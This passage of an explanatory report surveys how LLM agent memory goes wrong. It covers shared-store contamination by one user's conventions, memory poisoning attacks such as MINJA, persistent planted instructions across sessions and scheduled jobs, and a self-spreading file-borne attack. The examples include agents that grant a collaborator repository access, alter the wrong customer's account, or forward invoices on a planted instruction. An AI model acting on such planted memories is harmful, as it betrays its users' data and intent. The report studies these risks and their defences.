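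The table shows the percentage of later runs that the stored convention contaminated.

| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| Transformation | 68.9 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| Procedural | 44.4 | 63.6 | 66.7 |
| All | 59.6 | 70.7 | 57.4 |

According to the paper, the figure for transformations in Slack is low because a change of format rarely makes a chat message wrong, whereas a rounded number fails a test that expects the exact one. The differences between types are less certain than the decimals suggest. Slack has three conventions of each type, so each of its rates is based on at most 27 runs. The three repeats of a pair probably add little information beyond the first, because the researchers set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

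### What the rates are conditional on

These rates mostly measure how the model acts once it has the record, so they don't show that users of a shared agent get a contaminated answer more than half the time. Yang and colleagues chose later requests that the convention could plausibly spoil, and in the hospital tests they worded the two requests alike so that the search would find the record. EHRAgent's store contained four older records and the new one, and each search returned four of the five. The test therefore made the write step certain and the read step nearly certain.

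In a busy store, far more records could fill those four places. If, hypothetically, a search returned the convention for one related request in twenty, the MIMIC-III rate would fall from 59.6 to about 3 per cent of related requests. Nobody seems to know how often a search would really return it, which depends on how many records a firm keeps and how similar its employees' questions are.

The test also has no third condition in which the agent stores the earlier request without its special clause. Any extra example in the prompt can change a model's answer, so some of the measured effect might not come from the convention. The presence of an extra example is unlikely to explain much of the effect, since many of the wrong answers plainly follow the convention, as "nonzero" does.

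GPT-4o dates from 2024. The closest test on newer models comes from *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen 3.6-27B, DeepSeek v4-flash, Gemma 4-26B and Gemini 3 Flash. In one condition, the agent could see other users' preferences alongside the current user's. The software labelled which were which and reserved at least seven of ten places for the current user's preferences where possible. The agent was also instructed not to apply other users' preferences over the current user's.

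The agents sometimes applied one user's preferences to another user's request. One user's stored preference was for extra ice in a milk tea, but Qwen ordered it hot, as another user had, and attributed the choice to the first user's own earlier preference. DeepSeek bought a business-class ticket for a user who should have flown economy, because another user preferred business class.

To count such cases, Hu and colleagues examined failed tasks where the agent had seen other users' preferences. A model flagged suspicious failures, and each counted only if three further judgements by the same model all agreed. They confirmed 235 cases among 6,809 failures on service tasks such as ordering and travel, and 166 among 4,904 on coding tasks, about 3.4 per cent in each. On coding tasks, the rate ranged from 0.3 per cent with DeepSeek to 10.7 per cent with Gemma. These counts exclude any cases the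 first screening missed, so the true rates could be higher.

These percentages can't be compared with the 57 to 71 per cent from the paired test. Hu and colleagues counted only failures, did not choose preferences to clash with the task, and gave the agent labels and warnings that GPT-4o did not have. The gap therefore doesn't show that newer models are better at recognising which person a rule belongs to. The result does show that labels and warnings did not stop the error in any of the four.

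### Cleaning the record before the agent stores it

The trouble starts when a local rule enters a shared store, so Yang and colleagues built a write-time sanitiser to remove such rules first. A separate GPT-4o call rewrites each exchange before the agent saves it, keeping the question, the facts and the steps that others could use, and leaving out personal preferences, formats and definitions. If the call can't separate the two, the agent saves nothing from that exchange.

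In Slack, this reduced the contamination rate from 57 to 6 per cent. It worked less well for the hospital databases, where the rate fell from 71 to 33 per cent on eICU and from 60 to 41 per cent on MIMIC-III.

The difference lies in what the agent stores. A Slack record is conversation, so deleting the sentence that states a rule removes most of the rule. An EHRAgent record also contains working code, which the sanitiser mostly left alone. In one example, a user asks for the absolute change in a patient's respiration value. The agent's code subtracts the lowest value from the highest, when it should have compared the last with the first. The sanitiser removes the request for an absolute value from the question, so the record looks clean, but the code stays. A later user who asks for the signed change gets 26 instead of −1.

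How much of a rule survives sanitising depends partly on how much code the agent copies. The sanitiser cut transformation errors from 67 to 7 per cent on eICU, but only from 69 to 47 per cent on MIMIC-III, where the rules about rounding and dates were similar. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries need to join at least three. Yang and colleagues think the agent reuses more old code when writing its own is harder. A rounding rule uses a particular function call that a better sanitiser could find and delete, but a procedural rule can shape the whole program, including the order in which it joins tables and the intermediate totals it computes. The sanitiser reduced errors from procedural rules the least, from 44 to 41 per cent on MIMIC-III and from 64 to 50 per cent on eICU.

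Even these results may overstate how well the sanitiser works. Its prompt lists the kinds of rule to remove, including rounding, dates without a day, costs in thousands of dollars and "zero/nonzero" answers, all of which are among the 34 conventions in the test. It also lists words that tend to introduce such rules, such as "For" and "Please". A firm could not write such an exact list for conventions it had not yet seen. Yang and colleagues report how much contamination remained but not how much useful material the sanitiser removed, which would matter to anyone who shares a store to reuse experience.

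Many of the remaining errors were not visible to the user, which makes an incomplete defence harder to accept. With the sanitiser, 84 per cent of the eICU failures were wrong answers. Without it, 98 per cent of the contaminated eICU runs ended in a wrong answer and 2 per cent in no answer. On MIMIC-III, also without the sanitiser, 59 per cent ended in a wrong answer. The more complicated code for MIMIC-III was more likely to break when the agent changed it, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

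Hu and colleagues' system, ShareMem, divides memory differently, putting procedures in a common pool and keeping preferences in a separate store for each user. A shared entry for ordering drinks would include a step for looking up the customer's preferred temperature, but not the temperature itself. The software controls whose preferences a search can reach, so the model can't request another person's. This design achieved higher average task success than also sharing preferences, for all four models and in both benchmarks that included preferences.

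The shared procedures also had benefits. In tests on recorded web pages, agents with no experience of their own on a site chose the right step 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more often with ShareMem than with private memory alone. With Qwen, this advantage disappeared when nearly all users had some experience of the site. It also nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues built the memories from the agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, instead of from human demonstrations. In that case, the shared pool passed on poor procedures along with good ones. Yang and colleagues' sanitiser also handled procedures worse than other kinds of content, and Hu and colleagues' audit looked for borrowed preferences but not for borrowed methods that did not suit the task.

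### Drift in one person's long-term memory

A separate store for each user would have prevented the wrong count of patients, but a single user can cause the same kind of error across their own tasks. Alice might tell the assistant to stop asking for permission before it tidies her calendar, and later find that it has paid a supplier without asking.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines how such permissions get into long-term memory. The researchers used OpenClaw, which keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files, with four models: Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.20. Their benchmark has 350 settings for each model. Seventy are ordinary conversations of 24 user messages, in English or Chinese, and the rest are copies of these with one planted instruction. After each conversation, the researchers compared the files with their original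 state.

They rated the changes with a Harm Score. For each changed file $i$, fixed text patterns give a severity from 0 to 3 for weaker confirmation ($a_i$), wider use of tools ($t_i$) and more action without asking ($u_i$). The score adds up the averages, with a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3 for the importance of the file:

$$HS = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{a_i + t_i + u_i}{3}.$$

The main memory file has weight 3, so it can add at most 9 to the score. Average scores for ordinary conversations ranged from 3.9 with Grok to 6.7 with MiniMax. Planted instructions made surprisingly little difference, probably because the conversation already contained requests much like the planted one. With Kimi and MiniMax, the average over the four planted versions was slightly below the score of the ordinary conversation.

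The test can give its maximum score to an assistant that is following instructions. In the example that Xu and colleagues give in full, the user is preparing a summary for a team meeting and tells the assistant to do small actions directly. The assistant records this as a default, and the file scores the maximum of 9. But the user also says to "default to direct handling" for similar operations later, extends the habit to expenses and status reports, and ends by asking the assistant to carry it over to similar tasks from then on. It would be contamination if the assistant applied the default to something the user did not have in mind, such as a payment. The study did not test that, because the researchers reset the files after every conversation and scored only the text in them.

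Two checks give the findings some support. Fifty real conversations from public collections, expanded into the same 24-message form, also produced risky changes, though with lower scores. In the second check, seven people reviewed 40 changes blind. The score flagged 87 per cent of the changes that most of them considered risky, but also many that they considered minor.

Their defence, StateGuard, has one or more other models read the changed lines after each interaction and undo the dangerous ones. The strongest version brought the average score down to 0.14 or less for every model and missed only 4 or 5 per cent of the dangerous changes, but it also undid between 49 and 61 per cent of the harmless ones. Forgetting that much of what the user says would make a personal assistant much less useful, and Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of deleting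 them. This seems better anyway for a permission such as "no need to ask", because the user can say which tasks it covers.

A user can also strengthen a wrong record without noticing. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent mentions or assumes something personal from its stored profile, the user replies consistently with it, and the agent adds the reply to the profile as further evidence. If the assistant wrongly concludes that Alice prefers short reports, it may keep giving her short reports and treat her thanks as confirmation.

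### Which kinds of content persist

A stored mistake would matter less if models tended to correct it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested whether they do for several kinds of content. Wang defines a persistent semantic entity as behaviour that the software ties to a name, that an event triggers, and that can pass from one task or agent to another. In one example, an agent registers a date-formatting tool called normalize_data that writes the year first. Another agent calls a tool by that name, expecting the month first, and gets dates in the wrong format, although the log records a successful call.

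Wang put false facts, preferences, instructions or a speaking style into the agent's setup and checked whether its answers reflected them. This affected all 20 models in the main comparison, at rates from 20 to 100 per cent. Unlike the hospital conventions, this content was planted deliberately, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary use would cause trouble. Wang's test of how long each kind of content lasts is more useful. Wang inserted unrelated messages into conversations with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and checked again after ten turns, with ten runs for each kind. Preferences and instructions still affected every run. A planted sign-off appeared in nine runs at first but in only one after ten turns. From the start, the model rejected the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, though two Qwen models accepted false facts and kept them.

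Wang's explanation is that a model can check a claim about France against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. The same applies to most of the conventions in the hospital test. Nothing a model knows about the world contradicts the claim that "last year" means the past 12 months, or that a report should count each patient once. If this is right, more knowledgeable models will not necessarily make fewer of these errors.

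Wang also tried having a model check the answers. A separate call that did not see the contaminated context reduced contamination by 20 to 79 per cent across eight models, with a median of 36.5 per cent. A check within the same context was much less reliable, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it slightly increased contamination. The separate check worked better for facts than for preferences, which fits the explanation, since the checker also lacks information about what the user wanted.

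Some of these numbers have changed between versions. The conference abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reported that contamination tripled along a chain of agents and that a planted speaking style lasted as well as a preference did. The revised paper reports that contamination rose from 40 to 75 per cent over four agents and that the style mostly faded, and it withdraws several significance tests. The difference between preferences and facts on Llama is large enough that corrections of this size would not erase it, but it was measured on one small model over ten turns.

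### Whether this is a security fault

Nobody in the hospital test broke in, read a secret or exceeded a permission. When the error is a cost rounded to the nearest dollar, it is therefore reasonable to treat contamination as a quality problem, like a bad translation, and leave it to the people who maintain the agent's accuracy.

It does not fit the 1975 concern with unintended information paths, though. B's definition of "last year" reached C by such a path, and an attacker could use one too, as MURMUR's attacks did. Someone who wanted a survey to fail could write the same rule about #general, word for word, and a filter for malicious text would miss it because the rule is harmless where it belongs. The other 1975 reason, certification, also applies. The code that counts each patient once is correct for the utilization review but wrong for the next user, so no fix to the code itself would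 satisfy both.

Sometimes one ordinary mistake causes both an error and a leak. In a retail test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), two customers matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong one first, agents changed that person's account and revealed data from it, without any attack. Showing the agent every match reduced both problems, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street name. Having the user supply a street and the server check it worked better, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched. The paper adds that a real service would still need authentication, because anyone who knows the street can pass the check.

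A stored "no need to ask" affects security more directly, because it removes the confirmation that is often Alice's last chance to stop a payment prompted by an injected instruction.

The quality view is right that, among colleagues, only someone who knows what the next user needs can say whether a given change is an error. This is why Yang and colleagues had to start with requests whose right answers they already knew.

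## Planted instructions that outlast the task or user they came from

Alice's remark about Swiss francs got into the memory store by accident, but a fraudster can plant a memory deliberately. Suppose he sends Alice an email claiming that she wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain what memory adds to prompt injection. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the claim as Alice's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

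The harness tests showed that saving the text can also give it a more privileged role. It arrives as a tool result and returns in a later session as the assistant's own note, often in the system role. A filter that inspects incoming documents misses the attack in that session because none of those documents contains it.

A planted instruction can pass from one user to another, or from one task to the next for the same user. Bob can interfere with Alice's work only through a store they both use, so separate stores would stop him. The fraudster's email can work through Alice's own store, which she has good reason to keep between tasks.

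### One user's questions that change another's answers

An ordinary user can plant instructions that affect other users just by asking questions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker can't edit the memory store or change anyone else's requests. One target was EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent described earlier. On one of its databases, the attacker's aim was to make questions about one patient return another patient's data.

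The attacker asks ordinary questions about the victim patient and adds a false explanation for looking under another patient's number. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the software saves the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then asks again with a shorter explanation, and the agent fills in the rest from the saved records. After several rounds, the store contains innocent-looking questions followed by reasoning that switches the patients. When a doctor asks about the victim patient, the search returns these records as examples and the model imitates them.

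Across three kinds of agent running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2 per cent of the attack questions produced a record with the false reasoning. The agents' answers followed that reasoning for 76.8 per cent of the later questions about the victim. This rate ranged from 57 per cent on the MIMIC-III database to 99 per cent for a shopping agent running GPT-4o.

These rates are for a store that all users share and that contains no competing information. The test mixed the attack questions with harmless ones from other users, none of which concerned the victim. Even so, adding more harmless questions reduced the attack's success on MIMIC-III, from 68.9 per cent with 25 to 31.1 per cent with 100. Success stayed above 80 per cent on the other hospital database and the shopping site.

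Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a store that already had six harmless records, including two correct answers about the victim patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62 to 6.67 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94 per cent to zero with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama still accepted the false records almost every time but followed the correct examples. The test was small, with one pair of patients and one final question, and each attempt used two attack questions, whereas Dong and colleagues used fifteen. But it suggests that a patient whom staff often ask about is much harder to attack than the averages imply, though this may not be true of a newly admitted patient.

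*MemPoison* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, found that MINJA's records are also retrieved for unrelated questions. Accuracy in its tests was 0.5 with one planted record and below 0.2 with four, so users might well notice a problem. Dong and colleagues measured average losses of less than two points on three of their four datasets. The two studies used different memory systems, which may explain the difference.

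It is also unclear how common such shared stores are. Dong and colleagues cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but that setting lets OpenAI train on conversations, which is different from putting one customer's notes into another's context. They also argue that an attacker could get around separate stores by taking over someone's account, which is possible but much harder than typing a question.

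Filtering the questions worked poorly. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly what to look for, it flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 for the shopping agent. When they gave it a general warning about risk instead, it flagged 53 of the shopping attack questions but also 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III.

### A false correction inside a correct answer

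The attacker in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* is one agent in a team of three. The agents discuss each question and vote on an answer. If the answer is right, the software saves the whole discussion. The malicious agent helps the team get an early question right, but also adds a false "correction" to the discussion that applies only to a particular later question. Its teammates have little reason to object, because the correction doesn't affect the question they are answering.

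The table shows how often a team running GPT-5.4-nano then gave the attacker's wrong answer, as a percentage of the questions it would otherwise have got right.

| Question set | False claim made in the discussion, no stored record | Attacker planted a record, then left | Attacker planted a record and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
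| MedMCQA (medicine) | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |

As in the tests with Gemma4-31B, the claim influenced agents far more when it appeared in a stored record than when one teammate gave it as an opinion. In a medical case, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but still deferred to the stored guidance. On MMLU-Pro, the search found the false record in most cases, but the record changed the answer in only 38 per cent of them, probably because the agents could work out the answer themselves. This fits Wang's explanation that models resist claims they can check.

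G-Memory, a more selective memory system, retrieved a false record only about half the time and cut the attack's success rate to between 22 and 40 per cent. An auditing agent that read the discussions afterwards reduced the success rate on TruthfulQA from 79.5 to 45.8 per cent. On MedMCQA, the rate fell only from 79.1 to 67.2 per cent, because medical claims are hard to check from a transcript.

The attacker had considerable advantages. It knew the later question in advance, and its record had little competition because the store held at most ten earlier discussions, all from the same question set. A real team's work is less predictable. But the weakness in the storage rule doesn't depend on these advantages. Under the rule, a correct final answer certifies everything in the discussion, even though it is no evidence for the other claims.

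### One email, then five new sessions

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of planted instructions that carry over from one of a user's tasks to another. Its benchmark, CarryoverBench, has 101 attack tasks built around 12 ordinary personal-assistant jobs, such as managing email or booking travel. In each attack task, the attacker puts text into something the agent reads and then does nothing more.

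The text can take effect through three channels. Thirty-five tasks use the instant channel, an ordinary prompt injection that has to work in the same session. In the 36 latent tasks, the agent saves the instruction in a memory file, which the software loads into every later session, and acts on it when the user returns to the same subject. In the 30 autonomous tasks, the agent adds the instruction to its scheduled jobs, and a timer later starts the agent to carry it out with nobody present.

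For the latent and autonomous channels, fixed rules check separately whether the agent saved the instruction and whether it later carried it out. Xu and colleagues ran five rounds after each planting attempt, every one with a fresh agent and an empty conversation, so the instruction could only come from the files. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr(\text{plant}) \times \Pr(\text{trigger} \mid \text{plant}).$$

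Planting is the write step $W$ from earlier, and triggering combines reading and acting. In the autonomous channel, Qwen3-235B saved 28 of the 30 instructions, a planting rate of 93.3 per cent. It carried out 25 of those 28 in at least one round, a triggering rate of 89.3 per cent. The attack success rate is the product of the two, $0.933 \times 0.893 = 0.833$, or 25 out of 30.

The next table gives each channel's success rate as a percentage of all its attack tasks. Rounds 1 and 5 are the first and last sessions after planting.

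| Model | Instant | Autonomous: planted | Round 1 | Round 5 | Latent: planted | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |

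Triggering did not measurably decline over the five sessions. The largest changes were two tasks out of 30, as when Gemini's autonomous successes fell from 17 to 15. Little could have caused a decline, since each round gave a new agent practically the same input. The result shows that the agents did not clean up their own files, but not how long an instruction would last in a file that a busy user's assistant keeps rewriting.

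Xu and colleagues point out that the latent trigger rates are also an upper bound, because every follow-up request returned to the subject of the planted note. Most of Alice's requests on a normal day would have nothing to do with that subject. The autonomous rates don't have this problem, since a timer starts those jobs regardless of what Alice is doing.

The wording of the test software, Nanobot, probably accounts for some of the high trigger rates. Nanobot loads the memory file with a directive to apply saved preferences automatically, "no confirmation needed", and wakes the agent with an instruction to execute scheduled jobs exactly as written, so an agent that obeys a planted note is also obeying its operator. When Xu and colleagues repeated the latent tasks in another runtime, Hermes, the attack success rate fell for all four models tested, from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent with Qwen and from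 22.2 to 5.6 per cent with Claude. They attribute the drop to the models' own caution, because Hermes's scanner for malicious memory entries matched none of the 89 attack files.

The three defences tested all work by giving the model more text. One adds general principles about treating saved files with caution, another tells the agent it may inspect and edit those files, and the third labels them as untrusted. All three mainly affected planting. With the principles, GLM-5's autonomous planting rate fell from 40 to 3.3 per cent and Claude planted nothing, although Claude's score on its ordinary work also dropped by about nine points. Qwen planted more latent instructions than before. Agents with permission to edit their files never corrected or deleted an entry during the trigger rounds. The untrusted label reduced Qwen's overall success rate from 66.7 to 48.5 per cent, but Qwen carried out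 its saved instructions about as often as before.

When an instruction is planted, the model is reading a stranger's email that asks for something odd. Later, it reads the instruction as a note in its own file that looks like any other note. GLM-5's results suggest that a check at this later stage is better placed just before the model sends something. GLM-5 carried out fewer than half of the latent instructions it had saved, because it asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. Ordinary software could make the same check on the address without judging the note.

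### Sessions, memory records and skills

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three places where an attack can be stored to take effect later: the session, the memory store and skills. The session here is the conversation history that stays in context from one request to the next, and a skill is a saved procedure that the agent follows for a certain kind of job. The benchmark has 1,896 cases with simulated tools. The table gives average success rates (%) across seven models, next to the rates when the same attack had to work within a single request.

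| What the attacker plants | Single request | Session | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| A false fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

Skills were the most vulnerable overall, at 45.3 per cent, compared with about 40 for sessions and 35 for memory. But false facts did the most damage in the session. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and it deleted a different product because the saved product number came from the attacker. The agent had used the right tool, so a check on tool choice would not have caught the error.

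The second row shows why an attack that can't succeed immediately may still be dangerous. In one run, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. Before listing them, the agent asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, then gave the collaborator access to the repository.

The averages hide large differences between models. For planted instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more vulnerable through skills than through memory (92.6 against 25.3 per cent), Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable through memory, and DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable through the session. A designer who protects only skills because of the average may therefore miss the main weakness of the model in use. The ranking also depends on timing. When Li and colleagues added up to 20 interactions to the test of false facts, success through the session fell from 62.7 to 40.7 per cent, while success through skills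 barely changed.

Results were similar with real tools. In OpenCode, a programming agent running in isolated workspaces, the attacks succeeded in 40.0 per cent of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. A monitor that checked tool results and blocked unsafe writes to memory or skills worked better than a prompt or a filter on tool results alone, but it only cut the average success rate from 31.8 to 16.4 per cent.

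### What clearing the chat leaves behind

Alice might start a new conversation when something looks wrong. This clears the session, but it doesn't help if the next task loads the same memory file. Every trigger round in CarryoverBench began with an empty conversation, so its figures already show what happens after a reset.

An attack that fails in one conversation can still succeed in a later one. Li and colleagues took cases in which the agent had saved the planted content but not acted on it, and made another request in a new session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of saved memory instructions that eventually succeeded rose from 41.0 to 85.6 per cent. These percentages exclude attacks that the agent never saved.

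Deleting the harmful note may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the original entry comes back, from propagation, where later writes copy it into new entries or old harmless ones. If the assistant forwards an invoice to the fraudster and then saves a summary of the job, the summary may contain the instruction too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a study in which agents learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all. An administrator can find the derived entries only if the software recorded which entries came from which.

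### Files that carry an attack between private assistants

Suppose Alice and Bob send each other documents, and each has an assistant with its own memory and no connection to the other assistant. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether an attack can spread through these documents, from a file into one assistant's memory, then into a file that assistant writes, and then into the memory of whichever assistant reads that file.

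The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people who ask their assistants to read, write and edit files, and put the attack into one file per group. An assistant counted as infected if its memory preserved the attacker's goal. On average, the attack infected 38 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47 per cent with Kimi K2.6, 85 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and 98 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of runs in which it spread from one assistant to the next until it reached a fourth ranged from 24 per cent with Luna to 76 per cent with DeepSeek. In three groups of 30 people, with three infected files per group, it reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running Luna.

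The main version of the attack depends on the attacker's server, which receives each new file from the infected assistant and puts back a clean copy of the attack text. Without this, the text degrades at every step because assistants paraphrase it or leave parts out. A firm could therefore block the main version by letting its assistants contact only approved addresses, though this would perhaps not stop every attack of this kind. A classifier that checked notes before the assistant saved them, much like the write-time sanitiser described earlier, flagged every infected note from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones.

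Planted instructions in shared files can survive a clean-up of the assistants' memories. One file in a DeepSeek run infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. An administrator who emptied every memory store would also have to find that file, or the next person to open it could restart the outbreak. In terms of least common mechanism, the assistants' memories are private but the document folder is still shared state, and the firm can't remove it because exchanging documents is part of the work. Checking the most widely read files first would probably help, since a fifth of the infected assistants in the larger groups caused 69 per cent of the transmissions.

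### Models that rarely save the instruction

An agent that never saves a planted instruction can't carry it into later tasks, and better-trained models save far fewer of them. In CarryoverBench, GPT-5.4 saved 1 of 30 autonomous instructions and 3 of 36 latent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 3 and 8, and Qwen3-235B saved 28 and 24. Caution doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Among the seven models that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-Flash had both the lowest overall attack rate, 11.2 per cent, and the highest task completion rate.

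A good result on one benchmark is weak evidence about another. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 carried out 35.2 per cent of the instructions aimed at its memory, although the same kind of attack succeeded only 3.7 per cent of the time within a single request. A patient attacker can also adapt to the model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 trial runs to find a version of its attack that spread among Luna assistants. It stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attacks were reaching a second assistant. Better training seems to have made these attacks much more expensive, which will deter many attackers but perhaps not one who can reuse the same text against thousands of people.

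A low planting rate also gives less protection when a single planted instruction stays in effect. GPT-5.4 later carried out all four of the instructions it had saved. If an attacker sent thirty differently worded emails, each with an independent one-in-thirty chance of getting an instruction into the schedule, at least one would succeed with probability $1 - (29/30)^{30}$, or about 64 per cent. At Nanobot's default setting, the agent would then read that instruction every half hour until somebody looked at the file.

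## Shared memory stores: leaks between users and access control

A stored note can do harm by revealing information to the wrong user, even if it doesn't change what the agent does. Suppose Alice tells the assistant that Keller AG, one of the firm's customers, has not paid since May and may close, and the assistant saves this. Later Bob asks about Keller AG before a sales call. If the software puts Alice's note into his context, the assistant may repeat it to him, although the firm lets only the finance department see information about customers' debts. This can happen with a true note that nobody planted.

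### How a search returns another person's note

Memory stores usually search by meaning. When the assistant saves a note, a program called an embedder, often a small model, converts the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) compares three embedders, which use 256, 384 and 1,024 numbers per text.

Bob's question becomes a vector in the same way. The software then compares the question's vector $q$ with the vector $n$ of each note, typically through the cosine of the angle between them:

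$$\text{sim}(q, n) = \frac{q \cdot n}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert n \rVert}.$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The software copies the notes with the highest values into the context. Suppose it fetches two notes, and the store contains these four (the similarity values are invented):

| Owner | Note | Similarity to Bob's question |
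|---|---|---|
| Alice | Keller AG has not paid since May and may close | 0.84 |
| Alice | Keller AG changed its bank account in June | 0.79 |
| Bob | Keller AG wants a quote for 200 chairs | 0.77 |
| Bob | Offer free delivery on orders above 5,000 euros | 0.41 |

Bob gets both of Alice's notes and neither of his own. The search has worked correctly, because the formula compares only the texts, not who wrote them. Engram, the open-source memory system in Deng's tests, ranks notes by a weighted sum of a keyword score and the cosine, but adding keywords doesn't help because neither score depends on the note's owner. A better embedder would not help either, since Alice's first note is the most relevant one to Bob's question.

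How often this happens depends on how much the users' questions overlap. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) measured it in a simulated online shop with 53 customers and notes from 910 earlier sessions. For 86 of 115 tasks, the five nearest notes included another customer's record. Yet the agent, a DeepSeek model, opened another customer's data in only one task in each condition. It scored between 97 and 99 with every kind of memory and with none. The paper treats this as a limit of the problem, not as evidence that memory is safe. Since the notes did not improve the agent's score, it probably made little use of them, and an agent that relies more on its notes might also reveal more from them. Agents in the same paper did, however, often use stored logins that belonged to other people.

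An attacker can also try to extract other users' records deliberately. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack that uses specially worded questions to make an agent reveal its stored records. The agents it targets have no session control, so one store can contain the records of all users. The paper suggests separating memory by user and session, which would limit how much an attacker can reach. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes two later attacks: ADAM, which adapts its questions to the answers it has already received, and MRM-MIA, which only tests whether a record the attacker already knows is in the store. Even that test can be harmful, because if Bob could confirm that the store contains a complaint about him, he would know that somebody had made it.

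### Three places to check the owner

MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, traces leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that in MemLeak's experiments with invented users, any of three remedies could block the leak: keeping a separate store for each user, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owns the fetched notes before they reach the model.

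In the Keller example, a separate store for Bob would return his two notes, and so would a filter that excludes Alice's notes before the software picks the nearest two. A check after the search works less well because the search still fetches Alice's two notes and the check then discards them. Bob gets nothing, although he has a useful note about the 200 chairs. To avoid this, the software would have to fetch more notes than it needs or search again.

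The late check also reveals a little about Alice. If Bob gets no notes on Keller AG although he remembers saving one, he can guess that a colleague has notes on the company. This violates noninterference, because his result depends on what Alice stored even though he sees none of her words. A filter on a common index can also leak information, but less of it. Keyword scores usually depend on how rare a word is in the whole collection, so Alice's notes can change the order of Bob's. Separate stores avoid both effects, so they are the natural choice for rival tenants.

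The remedies also fail in different ways. With separate stores, if the software picks the right store at the start of a session, no search in that session can reach another user's notes. With a common store, a filter protects Alice only if every search includes it. A check on the results can catch notes that a faulty filter let through, so a firm with a common store has reason to use both. But both need every note to be labeled with its correct owner.

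A firm can test its own store fairly simply. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject. It asks 300 questions on behalf of users who may see the answers and 300 on behalf of users who may not, such as a finance user looking for engineering documents. A question in the second group counts as a leak if it returns at least one passage the user may not see. The test also needs the first group, because without it a search that never returned anything would pass.

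### Colleagues who may know some things and not others

Separate stores would hide Keller AG's debts from Bob, but they would also hide facts that the firm wants him to have, such as a supplier's new address. Somebody has to decide which facts may pass between colleagues. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well language models make that decision. It consists of 265 invented workplace scenarios in six fields, including healthcare, aviation and public administration.

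The benchmark follows contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it matches the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. Each fact therefore has one label for whether it is suitable for the task and another for who is allowed to know it. If Bob is scheduling a meeting, he needs to know that Alice is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. The human resources department is allowed to know about the appointment. A single "private" label could not express this difference.

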